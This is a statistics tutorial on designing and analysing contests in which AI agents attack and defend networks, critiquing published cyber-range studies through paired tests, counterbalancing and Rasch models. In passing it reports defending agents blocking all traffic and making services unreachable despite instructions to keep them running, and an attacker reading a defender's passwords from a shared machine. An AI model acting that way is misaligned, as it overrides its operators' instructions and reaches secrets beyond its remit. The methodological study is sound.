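The choice of unit can decide a study's main result. *Cybersecurity AI* tested whether AI is better at attacking or defending, using 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. In each match, two AI teams defended identical machines while attacking each other's, which gave 46 team deployments. The attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine in 13 of them (28.3%), and the defending agent fixed at least one vulnerability in 25 (54.3%). Fisher's exact test, which compares two independent groups, gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference.

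The researchers knew that the two figures were paired, since they came from the same deployments, but deliberately ignored the pairing, arguing that this makes finding a significant difference "harder, not easier". That is true if teams that attack well also defend well, because a paired analysis removes the variation the two outcomes share. Here the two outcomes have a correlation of only 0.09, so pairing gains little. McNemar's test, which uses only the deployments where one agent succeeded and the other failed, compares 17 with a fix but no break-in against 5 with a break-in but no fix. Its p-value is 0.017, close to that of the unpaired test.

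The data have other sources of dependence besides pairing, though, and the argument fails for those. Both teams in a match defended copies of the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams fixed something or neither did. This corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.39, so the 46 fixing results carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. A fix by one team could also shut out the other team's attacker. Treating the 46 deployments as independent ignores this dependence and makes a significant difference easier to find. Combining the two deployments in each match and running a paired t-test on the 23 matches gives a p-value of 0.03.

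Some machines also came up more than once. The text reports 20 different machines with three repeated, but the results table lists 19, four of which appeared twice. The whole advantage for defence comes from those four, on which the agents managed 14 fixes and 2 break-ins. On the 15 machines that appeared once, they managed 11 fixes and 11 break-ins.

| Unit of analysis | Number of units | Advantage for defence (percentage points) | p-value |
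|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, unpaired (the published test) | 46 | 26 | 0.019 |
| Deployment, paired | 46 | 26 | 0.017 |
| Match | 23 | 26 | 0.03 |
| Machine, cluster-robust errors | 19 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Machine, wild cluster bootstrap | 19 | 26 | 0.10 |
| Machine, average per machine | 19 | 16 | 0.19 |

The last p-value is higher partly because the estimate is smaller. Averaging by machine gives a machine that came up twice the same weight as the others, which lowers the advantage from 26 to 16 points. Both weightings are defensible, as the platform drew the machines at random. With either one, the evidence for a defensive advantage on machines of this kind is weaker than a p-value of 0.019 implies, and it does not reach the 0.05 level that the researchers set. They finalised their analysis plan before collecting data, which kept them from picking whichever test gave the best result but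 did not ensure that they used the right unit of analysis.

The researchers also reported that the advantage disappeared when a fix counted only if the machine's services stayed fully available. Defence then succeeded in 23.9% of deployments, and they described attack and defence as near parity. Their 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack, but it too treats the 46 deployments as independent, so a gap of 15 points in either direction would be hard to rule out.

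Every agent in the contest ran on the same model with the same scaffold, so the study has one replicate for the question of whether AI systems in general are better at attacking or defending.

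## Paired and matched designs

If attacker A faces strong teams and attacker B faces weak ones, B may look better even if it isn't. A paired design removes most of this problem by having both attackers play every team. For example, a hospital IT department with an unusually alert night shift is harder for both attackers to beat, so its general skill has little effect on the difference between their results against it.

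### How pairing reduces the variance

For one team, let X be 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and let Y be the same for B. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two results and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is positive when A tends to beat the same teams as B. If both variances equal σ², the formula simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the average difference over n teams has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If A and B each met n teams of their own, the results would be unrelated and the variance would be 2σ²/n. Pairing therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ.

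Correlation between matches against the same team makes an overall success rate less certain, as the design effect shows, but it makes a comparison between attackers more certain. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the organiser can run 24 matches. If 12 teams each face both attackers, the variance of the overall success rate is 20% higher than it would be with 24 separate teams, but the variance of the difference between the attackers is 20% lower.

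### Twelve teams that each face both attackers

In this version of the invented 24-match exercise, A wins 9 of its 12 matches and B wins 4. Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as if they came from 24 different teams, gives a p-value of 0.10.

McNemar's test uses the pairing, as in the attack-and-defence contest. Here it counts only the teams that lost to one attacker and stopped the other, because a team that lost to both or stopped both does not help show which attacker is better. If A and B were equally good, each counted team would be as likely to have lost to A as to B. Suppose there are five such teams and all five lost only to A. Under that assumption, the chance of this result is 0.5⁵, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives a p-value of 0.0625.

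The totals of 9 and 4 do not determine how many teams split. Four patterns are possible:

| Lost to both | Lost only to A | Lost only to B | Stopped both | Correlation | Standard error of the difference (points) | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.41 | 14 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | −0.41 | 22 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | −0.82 | 25 | 0.23 |

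A leads by 42 percentage points in every row, but the evidence for that lead is much stronger in the top row than in the bottom one. The totals alone don't show this difference, so a report on a paired exercise should include the four counts.

If the seven teams with different results against the two attackers split 6 to 1, the correlation between each team's two results is exactly zero. McNemar's p-value is then 0.125, higher than Fisher's 0.10, because pairing removes no variance and McNemar's test excludes the five teams that had the same result against both attackers. Even the most favourable pattern does not reach the 0.05 threshold, because it has fewer than the six differing teams that McNemar's test requires.

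### When pairing pays and when it costs

Pairing helps most when teams differ widely in skill and the attackers struggle against the same teams. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, so 24 paired matches give the same precision as 48 unpaired ones. For the same number of matches, pairing also halves the number of teams the organiser has to recruit, but each team has to play twice.

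Results against attackers A and B may be less correlated than results from two matches against the same attacker. If A relies on stolen logins and B on unpatched servers, a team that watches logins closely may stop A every time and rarely stop B. The correlation can even be negative, and then pairing makes the comparison less precise.

Pairing also leaves fewer independent numbers from which to estimate the variance. Twelve paired teams give 12 differences, so the multiplier for a 95% interval from Student's t distribution is 2.20, compared with 2.07 for two separate groups of 12 teams. Pairing narrows the interval only if the reduction in variance outweighs the larger multiplier, which requires a correlation within pairs above about 0.11. With four paired teams instead of two separate groups of four, the correlation has to exceed about 0.41. These thresholds assume roughly bell-shaped data,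 so they are only a guide for yes-or-no outcomes.

A withdrawal does more harm in a paired exercise, because McNemar's test can't use the result of a team that drops out after meeting A. The models in the next section can still include that result.

When no team can play twice, the organiser can pair similar teams instead. Two hospital IT departments with the same number of staff and similar monitoring software could form a pair, and a coin toss would decide which one meets A. The variance formula is the same, but ρ now depends on how well staffing and software predict the outcome. Matching on something irrelevant, such as region, would bring the drawbacks of pairing without reducing the variance.

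### A plan in which no team sees a scenario twice

A team that defends the same network twice knows it better the second time, whichever attacker it meets. Using a different network for each match avoids this, but one network may be easier to break into. The order of the matches also matters, since a team may be more alert or more tired in its second match.

A counterbalanced plan spreads these effects evenly over the two attackers. In the 24-match exercise, the organiser builds a hospital network and a factory network and randomly divides the 12 teams into four groups of three. The last column shows the expected results if A's true lead is 30 points, the factory is 20 points harder to break into than the hospital, and every team is 10 points harder to beat in its second match.

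| Teams | First match | Second match | Expected lead of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A on the hospital | B on the factory | 60 |
| 4–6 | B on the hospital | A on the factory | 0 |
| 7–9 | A on the factory | B on the hospital | 20 |
| 10–12 | B on the factory | A on the hospital | 40 |

The four expected leads average 30 points, which is the true value, because each attacker plays every combination of network and order three times. A plan with fewer teams can give a biased estimate. If the organiser used only teams 1–3 and 7–9, A would always play first, and its expected lead would be 40 points. With only teams 1–3 and 10–12, A would always attack the hospital, and its expected lead would be 50 points.

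Teams 1–6 form a Latin square, a layout in which each attacker appears once in every row and once in every column, so they alone would be enough for a fair comparison of A and B. But all six would defend the hospital first. If attackers did worse on the factory, the organiser could not tell whether this was because of the network or because the teams had warmed up. Teams 7–12 repeat the square with the networks in the opposite order, which separates the two explanations.

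If the order of the matches has a strong effect, a splitting team is more likely to have lost its first match, so it is not equally likely to have lost to either attacker even if the attackers are equally strong. The organiser can allow for this by sorting the splitting teams by which attacker they met first and which match they lost, then applying Fisher's test to the resulting table. Suppose five teams split, all five lost only to A, and three of them had met A first. Dropping the assumption that order makes no difference raises the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.10.

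The plan does nothing to widen the range of networks, so any claim still covers little more than those two.

### When the first match changes the second

The plan cancels any effect of playing second that is the same for both attackers. It does not cancel carry-over, an effect that depends on which attacker came first. The organiser has to assume that both attackers affect the following match equally, and this assumption can easily be wrong.

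Suppose attackers A and B are equally good and each beats a fresh team 60% of the time. Half the teams meet A first and half meet B first. A is noisy, and teams that have met it learn to check their login records, which cuts B's success rate in the next match to 30%. B is quiet and teaches the teams nothing, so A wins 60% of its matches in either position, while B wins only 45% overall. The exercise would show a 15-point lead for A, and running it with 1,200 teams would make the organiser more confident in that result without correcting it. In general, if meeting A lowers the next attacker's success rate by c_A and meeting B lowers it by c_B, A's estimated lead is too high by (c_A − c_B)/2.

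In this example, comparing the teams that met A first with those that met B first would usually fail to detect carry-over. Attackers would win an average of 0.9 matches against each team that met A first and 1.2 against each team that met B first. With six teams in each order and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of that 0.3 difference is about 0.43.

Results from the first matches are free of carry-over because no team has played before. If the organiser assigned the order at random, those 12 matches form a fair unpaired comparison, with six matches for each attacker. The comparison is weak, however, because Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if one attacker wins at least five more matches than the other.

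Preventing carry-over is more practical than detecting it. A security team won't forget an attack in a fortnight, so a gap between matches won't work as it often does in drug trials, where it lets the first treatment leave the body. The organiser can instead withhold feedback until both matches are over, reset every password and log, and ask teams not to discuss the networks with one another, since teams 7–9 could learn about the hospital from teams 1–3. The AI attacker also needs a reset if its scaffold saves notes between matches. If A and B use very different methods and the teams are keen to learn, an unpaired design may be better.

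### Reversed colours in computer chess

Developers of chess programs have used pairing for years. Fishtest, the testing system for the open-source chess engine Stockfish, compares versions of the engine by playing them against each other from set opening positions. Some openings favour White, so the settings in Stockfish's *Running Fastchess* have the engines play two games from each opening, switching colours after the first.

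The pair of games is the unit of analysis. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, an engine can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 from a pair. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, a pentanomial model, which estimates the probability of each of these five scores, needs substantially fewer games than a model that treats each game separately as a win, draw or loss.

Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, estimated the correlation between an engine's two results in a pair at about −0.15. The correlation is negative because an opening that helps an engine in one game hurts it in the other. Fishtest adds the two scores instead of subtracting them, so the negative correlation reduces the variance by about 15%. Michel was unsure whether the correlation came from the openings or from closely related engines playing alike. The same doubt would arise with two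 attackers built on similar models, which may fail against the same teams because they make the same mistakes.

The benefit of pairing depends on the openings. In *Error margins via resampling (jackknifing)*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, Laskos found that counting by pairs reduced the variance by 10–15% for balanced openings and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for lopsided ones. In one test, two versions of Stockfish drew 1,531 of 2,000 games from balanced openings but only 654 from lopsided ones. When Laskos ignored the pairs, the stronger version's lead was 5.4 standard errors with balanced openings and 4.3 with lopsided ones. Counting by pairs raised these figures to 5.9 and 7.3, so lopsided openings were the better choice only with pairing.

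An AI attacker and a human team can't swap roles, but an organiser can still reduce the number of ties. A team that stops every attacker produces only ties, which don't help to rank attackers A and B. Teams and networks on which attackers sometimes succeed and sometimes fail will produce more splits, in which one attacker succeeds and the other fails. Choosing them also changes the population that the claim covers, so the organiser should describe the choice.

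Laskos also tested playing more than one pair from the same opening. Treating these pairs as independent understated the variance by 3% when the engines played to a time limit, and by a factor of 1.8 when each engine examined a fixed number of positions per move, which made the games more alike. For the same reason, an organiser who has each team play A twice and B twice should combine the four results into one difference per team.

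Chess testers also worry about carry-over. In *Testing with Openings and "Repeat" Option*, OliverBr reported that the engine listed second always seemed to have an advantage. OliverBr guessed that this was because the previous game had already filled its hash tables, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has analysed. The proposed remedy, alternating which engine plays White first, is the same idea as reversing the order of A and B.

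### The same network with and without a defender

An organiser can also pair matches by network, sending the same attacker against the same network with and without defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used this design with AI systems on both sides. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are files that prove it has broken into a machine.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-host network | Flags captured, 30-host network |
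|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent with access to all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The range in the second row covers three choices of host. The attacker achieved nothing against the two strategies that protected every machine, whether the defending agents ran on Opus 4.6 or on a smaller model, alias2-mini.

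The paper gives one result per condition and doesn't state how many sessions produced it. Both defending models share the same two undefended baselines, so all 16 defended results depend on those two. With one pair on each of two networks, McNemar's test could not give a p-value below 0.5.

The undefended sessions always came first. The attacker could save its findings to files, and its instructions told it to look for notes from earlier campaigns when it started. Any notes that survived an undefended session could have helped it in the defended ones, making the defence look weaker than it was. The experimenters also learned between sessions and changed the set-up as problems appeared. In one experiment on another range, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, from a computer that the two shared. The researchers then moved them to separate machines. When every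 defended session comes later, any such change can look like an effect of the defence.

The researchers also chose these two networks from a set of eight, partly because the undefended attacker had completed its chain of attack on both. If it succeeded partly by luck, it would tend to do worse the next time even without a defender, an effect called regression to the mean. Running new undefended sessions after choosing the networks would have removed this bias.

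Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain a fall from 20 flags to none, and the logs show a more direct cause. On the 30-host network, the defending agents set the firewalls to reject all traffic before the attacker could establish itself. This made every server unreachable, although the agents had instructions to keep services running. The judge of a live match would need to score service availability as well as flags.

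In longer sessions on professional cyber ranges, the defender's apparent effect depends on which undefended sessions are used for comparison. In a military scenario, the attacker compromised 16 hosts without a defender and none in either defended session. However, compromising 16 hosts took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended sessions lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. A fairer comparison is with an undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes, in which the attacker compromised only 3 hosts. In an enterprise scenario, the attacker compromised 6 of 13 hosts against the Opus 4.6 defender, fewer than in its best undefended session but the same number as in the other undefended session.

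In the shorter of the military sessions, the defender, alias2-mini, placed its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the machines under attack, and never detected the attacker. The attack failed mainly because the scenario already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts, but anyone who saw only the score would have credited the defender.

A single pair with good logs can show that a defence stopped a particular attack on a particular network, and how. It cannot show how often the defence would work, because one pair does not measure how much results vary between sessions. The researchers acknowledge that this variation calls for statistical evaluation instead of single runs. Six pairs of sessions on one network, with a coin toss deciding which session in each pair had the defender, could have produced a p-value of 0.03. The central agent cost between $1.31 and $6.41 a session,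 so the defence would have added little to the cost. In an exercise with human teams, only the defended session in each pair needs people.

### Matching after the fact

When nobody has assigned the groups, an analyst has to look for comparable teams afterwards. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025, shows how difficult this is. In the contest, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges. The teams solved puzzles and did not face defenders, so the contest is relevant here for its method.

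Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* divides the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate and averages these ratios over the challenges. The average ratio is 3.2 for all teams, 2.84 for the top 25%, 2.3 for the top 10% and 1.69 for the top 5%. Both groups tried the same challenges, so an easy challenge does not favour either. The teams were not alike, and the comparisons limited to top teams are an attempt to correct for that.

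The overall ratio of 3.2 partly reflects who entered. More than half of the human teams completed no challenge, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams, and someone who builds a hacking agent for a contest is unlikely to be a casual entrant. The incentives may also have differed. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes the event as an AI-only contest with $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. 0ca's agent came fifth, and 0ca's role was to start it and encourage it to try new approaches when it gave up. Other AI teams may have had much more human help, which makes "AI team" a loose category.

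Hack The Box interprets the falling ratio as a sign that AI raises the solve rate of elite teams less than that of others. That may be true, but matching on rank would tend to produce a falling ratio anyway, because rank is a result of the contest. If an agent lifts an average hacker into the top 5%, the comparison sets them against excellent hackers who got there unaided, which hides much of the agent's contribution. The ratio also has a ceiling, which falls as the human solve rate rises. If elite human teams succeed in 60% of their attempts at a challenge, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if the AI teams always succeed.

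The group sizes are also uncertain. Hack The Box filtered both kinds of team by "overall ranking percentile", which could mean the top 5% of each group or the top 5% of a combined ranking. The first reading would leave about 48 human teams and only 6 AI teams, so a few unusual teams could change the ratio considerably.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but this comparison is unmatched too. If the two groups were equally good, the top team would be human about 89% of the time, because 958 of the 1,078 teams were human.

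Matching on results from before the contest would be better, for example by comparing each AI team with human teams that had similar records in earlier events without AI. The agent could not have affected those records, but matching on them would not account for unrecorded differences, such as how many hours each team put in. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in a later Hack The Box contest, but cautions that this does not show they caused the high placings. Strong teams may have adopted AI sooner.

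Hack The Box could avoid most of these problems by having every team attempt half the challenges with an agent and half without, and deciding at random which half comes first. Each team would then serve as its own control. Carry-over would remain a risk, since a team that had watched its agent solve a forensics puzzle might solve the next one unaided.

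## Models that separate attacker strength from defender strength

A paired design needs both attackers to face every team, but schedules often don't allow this. A team may withdraw, a new attacker may join halfway through, or a hospital may be able to spare its staff for only one match. If attacker A then faces more of the strong teams than attacker B, a statistical model can correct for this by estimating the strength of every attacker and every team from all the results at once, provided the attackers have enough opponents in common.

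### Building the model

The model works in log-odds. Its baseline, μ, is the log-odds that an average attacker beats an average team on an average scenario. If μ is −1.10, that attacker succeeds 25% of the time. The next term is the strength of the particular attacker. If A has a strength of 1.10, its log-odds rise to 0, which is an even chance. The team's strength counts against the attacker, so a team with a strength of 1.10 brings A back down to 25%. Scenario difficulty works the same way. On a factory network with a difficulty of 1.10, A's log-odds against that team fall to −2.20, or 10%. For attacker i, team j and scenario k, the formula is

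log-odds of success = μ + a_i − t_j − s_k.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the attacker's strength and the team's. Adding one unit to the strength of every attacker and every team doesn't change them, so analysts usually set the average strength of each group to zero.

The formula assumes that A's lead over B is the same against every team, which is false if, for example, a team that watches logins closely hinders A much more than B. An attacker-by-team interaction adds an extra term for each attacker-team pair, which is positive when the attacker does better against that team than their two strengths predict. Once the model includes interactions, "A is stronger than B" means that A is stronger on average over teams, and B may still be the better attacker against some of them.

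### Attackers as test takers

Without the interaction, this is the model the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests. Rasch gave each pupil an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and set the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). Here attackers correspond to pupils, and each combination of team and scenario corresponds to a question with difficulty t_j + s_k − μ. The ratings in the next section use the same formula.

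Rasch's model also explains why McNemar's test can ignore teams that lost to both attackers or stopped both. Suppose a team meets A and B once each on equally difficult networks and loses to only one of them. The odds that it lost to A rather than B are the ratio of the two attackers' odds of success against it, e^(a_A − a_B). The team's strength cancels out of this ratio. If seven teams lost only to A and two lost only to B, the estimated lead of A is ln(7/2), or 1.25 log-odds units, however strong the teams were.

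Researchers now use this family of models, called item response theory, to compare AI systems. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) had 11 AI agents find and repair security flaws in 250 software projects, with four attempts at each, and fitted Rasch's model to the results. Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the estimated abilities ranked them in the same order as the raw pass rates. The model also put agents and tasks on one scale, so it could predict the chance of success on the task of median difficulty, which was 77% for the four best agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

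The model can change how teams rank when they faced different opponents. A team that stopped two strong attackers may be better than one that stopped four weak ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks, arguing that a task's failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because it doesn't account for how capable the failing systems were. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the one-ability, one-difficulty model to an incomplete table of agents' results on tasks. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, the fitted model assigned the higher probability to the success about 94% of the time. The model was fitted to these same results, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

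The same paper warns that the estimated difficulty also includes effects such as strict marking and noise, while the estimated ability includes the effect of the scaffold. In a live exercise, a team's estimated strength would include the effects of the judge's leniency and the staff's tiredness that day. Rasch's model also assumes that, once the strengths are given, one result doesn't affect another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that some AI benchmarks strain this assumption. A team that learns from its first match violates it.

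### Teams as a sample

The analyst can estimate each team's strength as a separate number, called a fixed effect, or treat the strengths as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimate the curve's spread. In the second case, the strengths are called random effects. Attackers A and B are usually treated as fixed because the claim is about those two.

A model can treat both teams and scenarios as random effects. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) sets out the method for psychologists who study language. In their experiments, a sample of people responds to a sample of words, and the conclusions should hold for other people and other words. The effects are crossed because each person sees each word, so the model can separate a slow reader from a difficult word. It could not do this if each person saw only their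 own words. The two organisations that CISA's attackers tested present the same problem, because each defended only its own network. The counterbalanced exercise with 12 teams crosses teams with networks, but two networks are too few to estimate how much networks vary, so the organiser would have to treat them as fixed.

Random effects matter most for teams with few results. Suppose the typical team loses 25% of its matches and team strengths have a standard deviation of 1.2 log-odds units, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.2. One team has played only two matches and stopped the attacker both times. The attacker's observed success rate against this team is 0%, but two matches are too few to make that a believable estimate. Using the typical 25% would discard the team's results. **Partial pooling** gives an estimate in between, the value that best fits both the team's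 results and the bell curve of team strengths.

| Team's record | Attacker's raw success rate | Estimate with a spread of 1.2 | Estimate with a spread of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped 2 of 2 | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| Lost 2 of 2 | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Lost 4 of 6 | 67% | 53% | 25% |
| Stopped 8 of 8 | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The estimate for a team moves further from 25% as the team plays more matches. It also depends heavily on the spread between teams. If teams barely differ, even eight results from one team hardly change its estimate.

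If a team withdrew after meeting A, its single result still adds information about A's success rate against teams in general, but only if the withdrawal had nothing to do with the outcome. Teams that leave because A beat them badly are not missing at random.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from AISI that fits models of this kind to AI evaluations. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst first states how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is (the **prior**), then uses the data to update those plausibilities (the **posterior**). In one example, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The raw average is about 78% because most of the questions tested reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subject scores, with a much wider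 interval. An attacker's average result would need the same correction if the attacker played 20 matches against a weak team and four against a strong one.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied similar statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates were close to simple averages and had narrower intervals, but they relied on extra assumptions. The method also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. In an example from NIST, models scored about 83% on each of two sets of questions, but on one set they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. Two groups of hospitals could differ in the same way if every hospital in one group lost a quarter of its matches, while in the other a quarter of the hospitals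 lost every match and the rest lost none. The balance between the two kinds of variation also determines whether a budget is better spent on new teams or on reruns.

### When each attacker has its own team

The model can't separate attacker strength from team strength if each attacker meets only its own team. Suppose A beats team 1 in 9 of 12 matches and B beats team 2 in 4 of 12. The attackers' log-odds of winning are 1.10 and −0.69, a difference of 1.79. The model fits these results perfectly if A is stronger than B by 1.79 and the teams are equal, if the attackers are equal and team 2 is stronger than team 1 by 1.79, or if the difference is split between attackers and teams in any proportion.

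Software may hide the problem. If the analyst enters teams as random effects, a standard fitting program can estimate the spread between teams as zero. It then reports that A leads by 1.79 with a standard error of 0.91, which gives a p-value of 0.048. The result looks significant only because a spread of zero treats the two teams as equally good. AI benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that an average score on part of a benchmark mixes the system's ability with the difficulty of the questions in that part.

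A **linked schedule** connects all the attackers and teams through chains of shared opponents, so that a model can compare attackers that faced different teams. With three attackers, team 1 could meet A and B, team 2 could meet B and C, and team 3 could meet C and A. Each pair of attackers then shares a team, and can also be compared indirectly through the third attacker. Item response models can similarly compare people who took partly different tests, according to *Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data* (2024).

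Indirect comparisons are less precise. If team 3 dropped out, A and C would have no team in common, and the analyst would have to add A's lead over B to B's lead over C, which also adds the variances of the two leads. The sum is valid only if each lead is the same against every team, so a linked schedule relies on interactions between attackers and teams being small. It is still far better than an unlinked schedule, which allows a comparison only if the analyst assumes the teams are equal.

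### When a team never loses

A team that stops all six attacks has an estimated strength of infinity if the analyst treats it as a fixed effect. The probability of six failures is 53% if the attacker's true success rate is 10%, 94% if it is 1% and 99.4% if it is 0.1%. This probability keeps rising as the rate approaches zero, so the best-fitting rate is zero, which has log-odds of minus infinity. Statisticians call this **separation**. Software typically stops at a large number and reports a very large standard error. Separation also happens in much larger studies. In the CWE-bench tests, 20 of the 250 tasks went unsolved by every agent in all four attempts, so the results set no upper limit on how hard those tasks are.

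Treating teams as random effects keeps their estimates finite through partial pooling, but an attacker's estimate can still be infinite. In the most favourable pattern of the paired exercise, five teams lost only to A and none lost only to B, so A's estimated lead, ln(5/0), is infinite.

A **weakly informative prior** on the lead, which rules out absurd values but leaves a wide range of plausible ones, keeps the estimate finite. For example, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 makes a lead of more than 3 units unlikely but not impossible. A lead of 3 units would raise a 50% success rate to 95%.

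A very wide prior can be less neutral than a narrower one. If an analyst gives an attacker's log-odds a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 65% of the prior probability falls on success rates below 1% or above 99%. Few organisers believe before an exercise that their attacker will almost always win or almost always lose.

### When the spread comes out as zero

Match results from six teams may show no sign that the teams differ, even when they do. Suppose each team plays four matches, and the attacker beats one team twice, four teams once and one team never. The six success rates have a variance of 0.025. If all the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.047. The analyst estimates the real spread between teams from the variance in excess of chance. Here there is no excess, so the estimate is zero.

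The model would estimate zero spread between teams in about 23% of exercises with six teams and four matches each, even if the true intraclass correlation were 0.2. This figure is approximate because the calculation assumes normally distributed data. With a spread of zero, the model treats all 24 matches as independent, which is the pseudoreplication it was designed to prevent, and the standard error of the success rate falls from 11.2 percentage points to 8.8.

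A prior on the spread prevents this. The usual choice is a half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centered at zero. With a scale of 1, it puts 95% of its weight on spreads below 2. The posterior then covers a range of spreads, including some well above zero, and this uncertainty widens the interval for the success rate.

The scale of this prior needs care. Several of the worked examples in HiBayES use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its weight on spreads below 0.2. With a spread that small, a team that lost four of its six matches would get almost the same estimate as one that stopped the attacker in all eight, as the last column of the partial pooling table shows.

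The tight prior did little harm in the HiBayES examples because they had so much data. The gap between Claude's coding and reasoning scores is 1.8 log-odds units, far larger than expected under the prior, but thousands of answers outweighed the prior. Luettgau and colleagues say their method works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, yet even the example they describe as short of data has 11,650 observations. An organiser with 24 matches should not copy those priors, because so few matches may not outweigh them.

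### Interactions that few matches can't show

Interactions are the hardest part of the model to estimate. If each of 12 teams plays each attacker once, the analyst has only one win or loss for each pairing and can't distinguish an interaction from luck. Repeating the pairings helps, but precision improves slowly. Suppose the organiser spends all 24 matches on two attackers, A and B, and two teams, with six matches for each pairing. At success rates near 50%, A's average lead over B has a standard error of 0.82 log-odds units, while the difference between its leads against the two teams has a standard error of 1.63. The organiser would need 96 matches to measure that difference as precisely as 24 measure the average lead. Even if A won 75% of the time against team 1 and 25% against team 2, and B did the opposite, the difference would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero.

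An analysis of a small dataset can easily miss a real interaction, as a teaching example by Baayen and colleagues shows. They constructed response times for three people reading three words under two timings, with an effect of timing that differed from person to person. The model recovered the average effect almost exactly, at −18.9 milliseconds against a true value of −19. But it estimated the correlation between people's general speed and their response to timing at −1.00, which the researchers recognised as a sign that it had too many terms for 18 observations. A test of whether the data justified the terms for personal differences in the effect of timing gave a p-value of 0.23, so a researcher who did not know how they had built the data would probably have dropped those terms.

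Larger studies do find signs of interactions. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar pass rates, 67.1% and 64.2%. But Claude had mixed results, with some attempts succeeding and others failing, on 66 tasks, compared with only 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Under Rasch's model, two agents with such similar pass rates would have mixed results on nearly equal numbers of tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that the leading agent changed from one type of security weakness to another. This is weaker evidence, because each type had only 17 to 40 tasks and the top four agents were within three points of one another overall, so the lead would sometimes change by chance.

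The AISI researchers found a related pattern on GAIA, a set of 165 practical tasks for AI agents. Models usually got the same result on every attempt at a task. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate for each combination of system and task vary around the predicted value, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial model. The extra variation has much the same effect as an interaction term. If live matches behave similarly, rerunning a pairing will mostly repeat the first result.

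An organiser who only wants to know which attacker is better on average does not have to measure the interactions. If the analysis takes one difference per team and treats teams as the units, the standard error already includes them. A model that omits interactions can make the same comparison look too precise, so the analyst should check whether the conclusion holds under a plausible interaction spread. Logs can help explain particular pairings. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) estimates interactions between coding agents and tasks partly from summaries of what each agent did. Its model has four parameters per task, far too many for an exercise with a few matches per team. But a judge who reads in the log that a team revoked A's stolen login three times has evidence of an interaction that the win-loss record can't provide.

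### Whether the priors decide the answer

Priors keep the estimates finite, but sceptics can object that with so few matches the analyst's assumptions decide the result. In the paired exercise in which five teams lost only to A and none lost only to B, changing the standard deviation of the prior on A's lead has these effects:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most plausible lead of A (log-odds) | A's success rate where B's is 50% | Probability that A is stronger |
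|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 76% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 85% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 99% |

The objection is right about the size of A's lead, which doubles from the first row to the last, but mostly wrong about the direction, since A is probably stronger under all three priors. In a **prior sensitivity check**, the analyst repeats the calculation with several reasonable priors and claims only what holds under all of them. Here the organiser could report that A is probably the stronger attacker, but should not give a figure for its lead without showing how much that figure depends on the prior.

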